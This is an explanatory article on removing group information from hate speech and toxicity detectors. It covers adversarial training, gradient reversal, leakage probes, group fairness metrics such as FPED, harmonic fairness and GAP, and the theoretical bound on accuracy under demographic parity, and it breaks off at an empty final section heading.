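# Accuracy and fairness when group information is removed from hate speech detectors

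## What group information is and how it is removed

A hate speech detector is a program that estimates how likely a post is to be hateful. Platforms use detectors to delete posts or pass them to human moderators, and social scientists use them to count hate speech in collections too large to read. Many detectors are wrong more often on posts about some groups of people than others, and some are wrong more often on posts in certain dialects. One remedy is to remove the information that lets a detector tell the groups apart. This may spread errors more evenly, but it may also make the detector less accurate overall, because whether a post is hateful can depend on whom it is about. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to work out how much accuracy is lost and whether the loss can be avoided.

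Much of the evidence comes from detectors of toxicity, a broader category than hate speech. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech attacks people as members of a group, but a comment can be toxic without naming any group, as in "What a piece of human garbage", an example from *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024).

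### From a post to a score

Another of their examples is the post "Muslims are being attacked daily", which annotators judged harmless. A detector first splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder then turns the tokens into a vector called the representation, usually a list of several hundred numbers. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) treats as standard a layout in which the encoder is a language model such as BERT, already trained on large amounts of text. Finally, a classifier, sometimes just one layer of weighted sums, converts the vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the post if the score passes a chosen threshold. The classifier's only input is the vector, which for this post will almost certainly differ from the one for "Christians are being attacked daily". Group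 information is anything in the vector that could be used to predict the group.

This becomes a problem when the detector treats the group's name as evidence of hate. Dixon and colleagues traced how that happens in a detector they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

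0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports 57.4% from a direct count. The word "muslim" appears in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments (both rounded), so a comment containing it is about twice as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

Training adjusts a detector to reduce its errors on the training data. Raising the score of every comment that contains "gay" reduces those errors quickly. Learning how the word is used in a sentence would reduce them further, but only if the data contained enough harmless comments with the word for the shortcut to cause many errors, and these data did not. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) note in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that models often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels unless something constrains them.

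Early versions of the Wikipedia detector gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The effect varies widely between groups. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the classifiers wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexuals but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, found that detectors from both industry and academia raise their scores when a post merely mentions certain groups, and that models often confuse negative emotion with hate. Such a detector would probably misjudge "Muslims are being attacked daily", because the post mentions a group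 and expresses negative emotion.

### Who is discussed and who is writing

The people a post discusses or attacks are its target group. The literature uses this term even when a post mentions a group without hostility. The speaker group is the group the writer belongs to, or the one that researchers infer from the writing. For example, a tweet quoted in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) begins "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh". It names no group, but its spelling and vocabulary suggest African American English, and an existing detector classified it as abusive.

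Encoders can learn information about a writer even when they aren't trained to. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on tweets for two tasks with no obvious connection to race, predicting a tweet's sentiment and predicting whether it mentions another user. They used dialect as a proxy for race and balanced the data so that race could not help with either task. A new classifier could still predict the writer's race from the representations, with 64.5% accuracy for the sentiment encoder and 71.5% for the mention encoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

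Removing information about the target group is different from removing information about the speaker's group. The target is part of the European Union's definition of hate speech, which Schäfer and colleagues quote and which refers to violence or hatred "directed against a group of persons". So a detector plausibly needs to recognize that some group is under attack, though perhaps not which one. The speaker's identity is not part of that definition, so in principle a detector loses nothing by ignoring it.

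Removing group information is less straightforward in practice. When people reclaim a slur and use it about themselves, their membership of the group makes the post harmless. A single word can also reveal both the writer's group and the group being discussed, as "gay" does in "I am a gay man". Xia and colleagues point out that some words common in harmless African American English are also common in abusive posts, so an encoder that hides the dialect may lose some of the vocabulary of abuse.

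### What the errors do to people

A false positive is a harmless post that the detector flags. If the platform deletes flagged posts, someone reporting attacks on Muslims can lose their post, and the subject becomes harder to discuss on that site. Jin and colleagues worry in particular about posts that condemn hate, since a detector can misclassify anger at hate as hate. A false negative is a hateful post that the detector misses. The post stays up, and Chen and colleagues note that the group it attacks becomes more exposed to abuse. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) describes both disproportionate censorship of some writers and inadequate protection of some readers from harassment.

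Who is harmed also depends on how the platform uses the score. Dixon and colleagues imagine a site that holds all comments for review, starting with the highest scores. Moderators would reach comments containing "gay" sooner, so people who didn't use the word would wait longer.

Newer models still have uneven error rates across groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared a BERT classifier trained for the task with Qwen3-4B, a language model that was only prompted. For posts about Christians, Muslims and Jews, it added up how far each group's error rate was from the three-group average. Qwen was more even than BERT on missed toxic posts, with a total of 5.2 percentage points against 30.9, but less even on wrong flags, with 21.1 against 5.8.

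Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, ran detectors on posts generated by language models. Among posts about gay people, Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. A typical mistake began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The original study's results did not show this pattern, and the replicators attributed it to their own choice of score thresholds. The same scores can produce very different error rates depending on the threshold.

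*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), the most recent test, gave four current language models 421 sentence templates in which only the name of the group changed. Each model exceeded 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences). Most differences between groups in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless sentences disappeared once the sentences were otherwise identical. But two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates where one of these models failed this way, it described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected-group status for the same sentence about another group. So for current models, missed attacks on women may deserve more attention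 than the wrongly flagged harmless posts that started this line of research.

### Three places to remove it

The crudest way to remove group information is to delete or mask the group's name in the input, so that the encoder receives "[blank] are being attacked daily". Garg and colleagues call this blindness. Deciding which words to hide is difficult. For a comparison model, Schäfer and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each identity label and masked the 751 words above a cut-off. The words masked for the label "Muslim" included "islamic", "mosque" and "quran", but also "world", "religious" and "europe". Masking also removes legitimate evidence. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), ignoring group names reduced false positives but made hate speech detection worse. Masking helps little with dialect, because dialect appears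 throughout a writer's spelling and grammar, not only in group names.

A second option leaves the text unchanged and trains the encoder to produce vectors from which the group is hard to predict. The usual tool is an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the group from these vectors while the encoder is trained to make it fail.

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and alters the representation it produces. Changing representations so that a chosen attribute cannot be predicted from them is called concept erasure. Chen and colleagues insert a filter between the encoder and the classifier. The filter is a small network that takes the encoder's vector and returns another of the same length. It is practical because it can be added to an existing detector. They also train the filter against an adversary, so this approach differs from adversarial training of the encoder mainly in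 which part of the model changes.

### Training against an adversary

The standard method for removing group information comes from image recognition. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted a classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, so they trained the encoder to hide which kind a picture was. The same method applies unchanged when the encoder is trained to hide the group instead.

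Three parts train together: the encoder, the hate speech classifier and the adversary. Call the classifier's loss L_task, a number that grows as its predictions of the hate label get worse, and call the adversary's loss on the group label L_adv. The encoder and the classifier adjust to minimise

L_task − λ · L_adv

while the adversary adjusts to minimise L_adv. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The weight λ fixes how much hiding the group counts relative to detecting hate. With λ at zero the encoder trains as an ordinary detector would, which gives the undebiased baseline for comparisons.

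Gradient reversal is a trick for doing all this in one pass. Neural networks learn by working backwards from the loss and computing, for every parameter, which small change would reduce it. This set of directions is the gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky place an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward the layer does nothing. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary's own parameters therefore move towards better predictions of the group, and the encoder's parameters move the opposite way. With θ for the encoder's parameters and μ for the step size, each step is

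θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)

Suppose the adversary correctly assigns "Muslims are being attacked daily" to the Muslim group. The second term then changes the encoder so that the post's vector is less recognizable as that of a post about Muslims. The first term keeps whatever helps classify the post as harmless. When the same features both reveal the group and help classify the post, the two terms conflict, and Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that removal may therefore hurt the main task.

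Schäfer and colleagues use a variant of this method with three group classifiers, each with its own λ. The classifiers predict whether the post mentions any identity, which class of identity it mentions (such as religion), and which particular identity. A negative λ trains the encoder to make a classifier more accurate instead of less, so the encoder can learn *that* a group is present while unlearning which one it is.

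Xia and colleagues train the encoder to push the adversary's output towards 0.5, equivalent to a random guess, rather than just to raise its loss. An encoder can raise the loss by making the adversary predict the wrong group with high confidence, but if the adversary is always wrong, flipping its answers reveals the group. In their final setting, the hiding term has 19 times the weight of the task term.

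Group information can remain in an encoder's representations even when the adversary predicts the group no better than chance. To test for this, Elazar and Goldberg froze the trained encoder and trained a new classifier, called a probe, on its representations. The group information a probe recovers is called leakage, and they found some in every setting they tried.

### The datasets

Nearly all of the experiments use the same few collections of posts, and the make-up of these collections affects the results. The largest is Civil Comments, introduced by Borkan and colleagues in 2019, which has nearly 2 million online comments labelled for toxicity. About 450,000 of them are also labelled for mentions of 24 identities, covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the data, used this labelled part in a public competition, so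 the dataset is also known by Jigsaw's name.

Schäfer and colleagues counted identity mentions in the 405,130 comments of the dataset's development portion and found them in 61% of toxic comments and 40% of non-toxic ones. By the same counts, comments that mention an identity are twice as likely to be toxic as those that don't (16% compared with 8%), though most are still non-toxic.

Measuring Hate Speech is smaller and built differently. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and had 11,143 annotators rate them. The questionnaire had ten items, including respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which still relies on the collection. A statistical model combines the answers into one continuous score,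 from calls for genocide to supportive speech, and corrects for how severe each annotator tends to be.

The collectors oversampled comments that looked either hateful or supportive toward groups, so the share of hate in the data differs from the share online. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) assigns a target group to a comment when at least half of the comment's annotators marked that group, and finds only 48 comments in the collection with no target. *The Peripatetic Hater* (2024) stresses that the labels record whether a comment mentions a group, not whether it attacks the group.

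Work on dialect mostly uses two sets of tweets, DWMW17 and FDCL18, named after their creators' initials and the year. DWMW17, by Davidson and colleagues, has about 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither. FDCL18, by Founta and colleagues, has about 100,000, labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. Neither records who wrote the tweets, so Xia and colleagues infer the dialect with an existing model and count a tweet as African American English when the model gives it a probability of at least 80%. Annotators had marked 97% of these test tweets as toxic in DWMW17 and 71% in FDCL18, partly because of their bias against the dialect. In DWMW17, a fairer detector could therefore show improvement on only 49 tweets in the dialect, the ones marked harmless.

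## How the cost and the fairness gain are measured

Removing group information can lower a detector's performance. The drop is measured from the undebiased baseline, which is the same detector trained without the removal. Whether there is a drop can depend on how performance is measured.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of posts that a detector classifies correctly. Because hateful posts are usually a minority, accuracy mostly reflects how a detector handles harmless ones. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, 9.6% of comments are toxic, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 90.4% accurate.

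F1 leaves out the harmless posts that the detector correctly passes. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so F1 is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 also calculates F1 with "harmless" as the class to find and averages the two scores, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

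Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and removal changes the detector's decisions as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Baseline | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 40 | 70 |
| Hateful posts missed | 60 | 30 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless posts passed | 880 | 840 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| F1, hateful class | 0.50 | 0.61 |
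| F1, harmless class | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The second detector catches 30 more hateful posts than the first but wrongly flags 40 more harmless ones. Total errors rise from 80 to 90, so accuracy falls by one percentage point, while macro-F1 rises by 0.05. If a paper reports only one of these metrics, the choice of metric determines whether the second detector looks worse or better than the first.

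AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the detector's scores instead of its decisions, so it needs no threshold. Borkan and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a hateful post) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of test posts that are hateful. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports both AUC and F1, as the common measures for imbalanced data.

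### Gaps between groups

A detector satisfies equalised odds if it has the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR) in every group. Dixon and colleagues measured how far a detector falls short of this with two sums over the identity terms t:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|

FPED stands for false positive equality difference, and FNED stands for false negative equality difference. FPR is the false positive rate over the whole test set, and FPR(t) is the false positive rate over the posts that contain the term t.

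Raw sums are awkward to compare, because they grow with the number of terms. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 terms and reported an FPED of 74.13 for their baseline. Since 51 differences between fractions can't add up to more than 51, that figure must be in percentage points or added up over several training runs. Chen and colleagues therefore divide by the number of groups, |T|, and then combine the two results into a harmonic mean that they call harmonic fairness (HF):

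nFPED = FPED ÷ |T|

nFNED = FNED ÷ |T|

HF = 2 × nFPED × nFNED ÷ (nFPED + nFNED)

Zero is the best value for all three metrics. When a test set has just two groups and no post belongs to both, nFPED is half the absolute difference between the two groups' false positive rates.

A useless detector can score perfectly on these fairness measures. If a test set has 100 posts about Muslims, 40 of them hateful, and 100 posts about women, 20 of them hateful, a detector that flags every post has an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0% for both groups. Because the rates are the same, nFPED and nFNED are zero, and so is HF if 0 ÷ 0 is treated as zero. The detector's accuracy is 30%. On a test set where half the posts are hateful, it would have an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. Chen and colleagues report almost exactly these scores for the method with the best HF in one of their tests.

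HF has a further problem of its own. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the hateful posts about one group and 50% of those about another, with equally many hateful posts about each. The overall FNR is 30%, each group is 20 points away from it, and nFNED is 0.20. Suppose also that the groups' false positive rates are nearly equal, so that nFPED is 0.001. Then

HF = 2 × 0.001 × 0.20 ÷ 0.201 ≈ 0.002

A second detector with 0.02 on both measures has an HF of 0.02. By HF, the first detector is ten times fairer, although it misses half of the attacks on one group. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the smaller of its two numbers. That suits precision and recall, where the smaller number is the worse one, but with gaps it means that one small gap keeps HF low even when the other is large. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, for example, one method has an nFNED of 0.084 but an HF of only 0.003.

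The true-positive-rate gap avoids this. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, take each class in turn, compute the share of its posts that the detector classifies correctly in each of two groups, and subtract. They then combine the classes with a root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps:

GAP = √((gap for hateful posts² + gap for harmless posts²) ÷ 2)

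The first detector above has gaps of 0.40 and 0.002, so its GAP is 0.28. The second has gaps of 0.04 and 0.04, so its GAP is 0.04, and the measure correctly ranks it as fairer. However, a detector that flags everything also has a GAP of zero, the best possible score.

Averaging over groups before subtracting can hide differences between them. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) compares marginalised groups with a non-marginalised one. Where there are several marginalised groups, such as Asian and Black people, it uses the mean of their rates. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts about one of these groups, 35% about the other and 20% about white people, the measured gap would be zero.

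Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, recommend measures of this kind when the aim is to do well by each group, and gaps or ratios when the aim is equality between groups. A gap can close because the detector gets worse for the group it served better. In the example with Muslims and women, flagging everything gives a worst-group accuracy of 20%, which is clearly poor. But flagging nothing gives 60%, and it would give 90% if only a tenth of the posts about each group were hateful. Taking the lowest accuracy across combinations of group and label fixes this problem, because a detector that flags nothing has 0% accuracy on hateful posts.

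The competition that Jigsaw ran on the Civil Comments data used a compromise between the average and the minimum, a generalised mean with exponent −5:

M = ((s₁⁻⁵ + … + sₙ⁻⁵) ÷ n)^(−1/5)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the groups' scores. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the ordinary mean is 0.80 and M is 0.71.

All of these measures except AUC need a threshold, but AUC can mislead when computed separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives higher scores to every comment containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Its AUC is 0.93 within each group, because it orders each group's comments well, but only 0.79 on all the comments together. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare across groups. One of their measures, BPSN AUC, is the chance that a toxic comment not about the group scores higher than a harmless comment about it. A low value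 is a sign of false positives. Another, BNSP AUC, is the chance that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless comment not about it, and a low value is a sign of false negatives.

Unlike Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap, these AUCs also fall when a detector is inaccurate but unbiased. For harmless comments, the gap depends only on how often a comment about the group scores higher than one that isn't, and it is zero when this happens half the time. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) found that its models ranked differently on this measure than on the AUCs. Random scores would get a perfect zero, so the average equality gap isn't enough on its own either.

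Every error rate depends on the labels, which is a problem when the annotators were biased. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) notes that earlier work on dialect, including that of Xia and colleagues, used FPR as its only fairness measure. FPR falls when a detector flags fewer posts, even if it also misses more hateful ones. The paper adds FNR and a ratio that needs no labels: the share of African American English tweets that the detector flags divided by the share of Standard American English tweets that it flags. By convention, values from 0.8 to 1.2 are acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the detector flags the same share of posts in both groups, which is called demographic parity. But if posts in one group are hateful more often, a detector with no errors would not have a ratio of 1.

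### Leakage

Removal methods change the vector and affect error rates only indirectly, so researchers also use probes to measure leakage, the group information that remains in the vector. Elazar and Goldberg count any probe accuracy above chance on unseen examples as leakage. They trained and tested their probes on data in which both groups had the same mix of task labels. Otherwise, if hateful posts were more common in one group, a probe could beat chance just by detecting which posts were hateful.

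The sentiment experiment shows that an adversary can fail to detect a writer's race even when some of that information remains. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary guessed race with 49.0% accuracy, slightly below chance. A probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%.

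This is probably because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing. The encoder can move the information to a part of the vector that the adversary hasn't yet learned to use, whereas a probe can train for a long time on a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets whose writers the probes consistently identified contained rarer words, which training may have adjusted too seldom. Stronger adversaries helped a little. With five adversaries at once, the probe's accuracy fell to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task.

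A probe can also exaggerate leakage. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated the experiments on age and gender. With no adversary, a probe recovered a writer's age group with 67.9% accuracy on tweets from the original collection, but only 50% to 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The probe had apparently learned chance patterns in the original collection, which a detector couldn't use against new writers. They didn't repeat the experiments on race. The race labels came partly from the words of the tweets, so the probe's signal may well be more stable there.

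In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained five probes of different kinds on examples held out from the encoder's training, and reported the most successful one. Shen and colleagues used only a linear probe, which can miss information that a neural network would find.

Leakage, even when measured correctly, is a poor guide to error rates. On data balanced like Elazar and Goldberg's, zero leakage guarantees demographic parity but not equalised odds, although they offer a proof that it guarantees both. Suppose half of the posts in each group are hateful, and the vector contains only the detector's final decision. The detector flags 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones in group A, and 70% and 30% in group B. It flags half of each group's posts, so the decision carries no information about the group, yet both kinds of error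 are three times as common in group B.

A probe given only the hateful posts would detect the difference, because group A's are more likely to be flagged. Parikh and colleagues ran such probes on tables of personal data and on chest X-rays, though not on text. On a dataset called Dutch, removing group information cut the AUC of the ordinary probe from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, and shrank the gap in demographic parity from 0.30 to 0.01. But the AUC of the probe that compared people with the same label rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the gap in equalised odds grew from 0.05 to 0.31. So a paper that reports only leakage hasn't shown that its detector's error rates became more equal between groups.

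### Pareto frontiers and single scores

Most removal methods have a setting such as λ that controls how much they remove, so each method produces a whole series of detectors. Suppose four of them have these results:

| Detector | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 18 points |
| B | 84% | 14 points |
| C | 83% | 16 points |
| D | 82% | 9 points |

B is a better choice than C because it is both more accurate and more even. The other three form the Pareto frontier, meaning that none of them can be beaten on one measure without a loss on the other. *FairPOT* (2025) acknowledges that some settings of its method for adjusting a model's scores can be worse on both measures than no adjustment. The frontier leaves the final choice to whoever runs the detector. This is useful because, as Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and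 accurate detection of toxic speech*, people may not know what they prefer until they see the options.

A frontier is useful only if both of its axes are good measures. If the vertical axis is HF, for example, a detector that flags everything is the fairest point on the frontier. A plot without error bars also favours the method tested with the most settings, because the frontier keeps only the best results and more settings give more chances of a lucky one.

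Researchers often want one number instead. The distance to the optimum is the straight-line distance from a detector to an ideal point with the highest accuracy in the experiment and no gap:

DTO = √((best accuracy − accuracy)² + gap²)

Suppose the baseline has 92% accuracy and a gap of 15 points on the test set of 1,000 posts above, so its DTO is 15. A detector that flags nothing has 90% accuracy and no gap, so its DTO is 2. *BLIND* (2022), which uses this score, recommends choosing an ideal point that reflects the application's priorities. When hate speech is rare, one might start by replacing accuracy with macro-F1.

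Shen and colleagues use a weighted sum, which they call Tradeoff. Accuracy makes up half of the score, GAP a quarter, and two measures of leakage together make up the other quarter, each relative to the best result among the methods they compare. When they used adversarial training to remove information about the writer's age from a detector of hate speech on Twitter, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.0% and Tradeoff rose from 0.95 to 0.96. By the formula, lower leakage added about 0.015, the smaller gap added 0.002, and the loss of accuracy took away 0.006. The score rose almost entirely because probes were worse at recovering age, and the detector's errors were hardly more even than before.

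Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under their whole trade-off curves, which avoids having to pick one setting first. But someone still has to choose where the curve ends. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) ends it at the fairness gap of the most accurate classifier, and also has to fix a penalty parameter. Good results at settings that no platform would use also raise a method's score.

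### What to check in a reported cost

To measure how much accuracy is lost through debiasing, a study needs a baseline detector that hasn't been debiased. Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers six debiasing methods and no ordinary BERT detector, so it can show which method is most accurate but not how much accuracy any of them lost.

The results also depend on how researchers choose which version of the model to report. Accuracy and leakage fluctuate during adversarial training, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) chosen for accuracy will show a smaller loss of accuracy than one chosen for fairness. Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest gap among settings whose accuracy stayed close to the best on a separate development set. They call a standard rule for this choice "desperately needed".

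Removing group information can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on the make-up of the test set. Shen and colleagues also trained a sentiment classifier on tweets in which 80% of the happy ones were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, and tested it on tweets where dialect and sentiment were unrelated. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 72.1% to 74.5% because it made the classifier rely less on dialect, which did not predict sentiment in the test set. In the hate speech data, training and test posts had the same make-up, so dialect still helped predict the labels, and adversarial training lowered accuracy.

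F1 changes with the share of hateful posts even when the detector's behaviour stays the same. A detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the posts are hateful and 0.43 if 5% are. Han and colleagues ask researchers to publish the number of posts for each combination of group and label, which would let readers spot such effects.

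Removing group information may shift all of a detector's scores up or down. If the researchers keep the old threshold after such a shift, some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from the threshold and would disappear if they reset it. A lower threshold alone could produce the change in the first table, where the detector catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues reset the threshold for each model to the point where the false positive and false negative rates are equal on a general test set. Reporting AUC as well makes it easier to tell a shift in scores from a real loss of accuracy.

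Finally, training starts from random numbers, called seeds, and different seeds give different detectors. Over ten runs, Shen and colleagues' adversarially trained hate speech detector had an average accuracy of 84.0% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, while the baseline's standard deviation was 0.04. A single run could easily have shown no loss of accuracy, or a loss of more than two points. The detector's average GAP was 17.3, against the baseline's 18.0, but with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the improvement could be chance. Dixon and colleagues' control model, which had randomly chosen comments added to its training data, had an FPED of 77.72, against the baseline's 74.13. Small groups add noise that more seeds can't remove. DWMW17 has only 49 harmless tweets in African American English, so one tweet changes the false positive rate for that group by two percentage points.

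## What theory says about when removal must cost accuracy

Some of a detector's accuracy loss comes from unstable training or a badly placed threshold, and better engineering could recover it. But if hateful posts are more common in one group than in another, part of the loss may be unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors of any detector that satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it flags the same share of posts in every group. The limit depends only on the share of each group's posts that is hateful, called the group's base rate.

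### The bound and its proof

Call the two groups' base rates p₀ and p₁. Call their error rates e₀ and e₁, counting missed hateful posts and wrongly flagged harmless ones alike. Under demographic parity,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

To see why, take 100 posts about one group, 30 of them hateful. A detector with no errors flags 30. Each hateful post it misses lowers that count by one, and each harmless post it wrongly flags raises it by one, so a detector that flags only 20 posts has made at least 10 mistakes. In general, if a detector flags a share q of the posts in each group, then

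e₀ ≥ |p₀ − q| and e₁ ≥ |p₁ − q|

Demographic parity makes q the same in both lines. The distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁ is at least the distance from p₀ to p₁, so adding the two lines gives the bound. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that distance. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a neural network, a list of banned words or a human moderator.

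Removing all group information from a representation forces demographic parity on every classifier that uses it. The two groups' vectors then have the same distribution, so any region of the vector space contains the same share of each group's posts. A classifier flags the posts in one region and passes the rest, so it flags the same share of both groups, whatever its threshold or training. Adding layers doesn't change this, because further processing can't restore a difference between the groups that the vectors no longer contain.

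### What the bound means for accuracy and F1

Suppose that 30% of posts about group A are hateful and 10% of posts about group B are. Under demographic parity, the error rates for the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points. A detector that flags 30% of the posts in each group can classify group A perfectly, but for every 100 posts about group B it must flag 20 harmless ones along with the 10 hateful ones. The table shows this detector's results on 1,000 posts when posts about group B make up half of them and when they make up 5%.

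| | Group B is half of the posts | Group B is 5% of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 200 | 290 |
| Hateful posts missed | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 99% |
| Overall F1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Error rate in group B | 20% | 20% |
| F1 in group B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the groups are equal in size, no detector that satisfies demographic parity can have an overall error below 10%. A detector that flagged 10% of each group instead could still reach 90% accuracy, but it would miss half of all hateful posts, lowering its F1 to 0.67.

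When group B makes up 5% of the posts, the lowest possible overall error is 1%, which is the smaller group's share multiplied by the difference in base rates. An experiment could easily miss a loss of that size, because the results of Shen and colleagues' adversarial training runs varied by more than that. Yet the detector in the table is poor for group B, where two out of three of its flags are wrong and it flags 22% of the harmless posts.

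The result is worse if the small group attracts more hate. If 30% of the posts about it are hateful and 10% of the rest are, a detector that classifies the large group perfectly flags 10% of the posts about each group, so it misses two thirds of the hateful posts about the small group. Its overall accuracy is still 99% and its overall F1 is 0.95. High overall scores are therefore no evidence that removal was harmless, and a study also needs to report error rates for each group.

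### Base rates in real data

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models used on data that differs from their training data, includes a version of Civil Comments. The base rates below come from the counts of toxic and non-toxic comments in that version's test set.

| Identity mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% |
| Female | 16,449 | 13.8% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 14.9% |
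| Male | 14,295 | 15.4% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27.5% |
| White | 7,969 | 28.2% |
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% |

Under demographic parity, the error rates for comments that mention Black people and comments that mention Christians would add up to at least 22.1 percentage points. The minimum is 13.9 points for Muslims and Christians, 3.4 for Black and white people, and 1.6 for men and women. The theoretical case against removal is therefore strong for some pairs of groups and very weak for others.

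Many comments mention none of these identities, and many mention several. A comment about Black Christians, for example, counts in two rows of the table. The bound on the sum of two groups' error rates still holds, because its proof doesn't require the groups to be separate. But the calculation of overall error no longer works, because it would count some comments twice.

If removal also hides whether a comment mentions any identity, comments that mention none count too. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, 14.9% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of those that don't, so the minimum is the difference, 8.1 points. The detector would also have to flag the same share of comments in every group. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments in the full dataset are toxic. A detector that flagged 8% of the comments in each group would catch at most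 a quarter of the toxic comments that mention Black people.

Base rates also depend on how researchers collect the posts. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a set of 6,822 posts labeled by members of the groups discussed and by outsiders, the toxic share ranges from 33.3% for posts about Jewish people to 48.1% for posts about Black people, a difference of 14.8 points. Both rates are far higher than in Civil Comments. The minimum error on a benchmark may therefore differ from the minimum on a platform. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training examples so that the base rates match while the encoder learns. The bound is zero when base rates are equal, but it becomes positive again if the detector must then satisfy demographic parity on posts whose base rates differ.

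### When removal is incomplete

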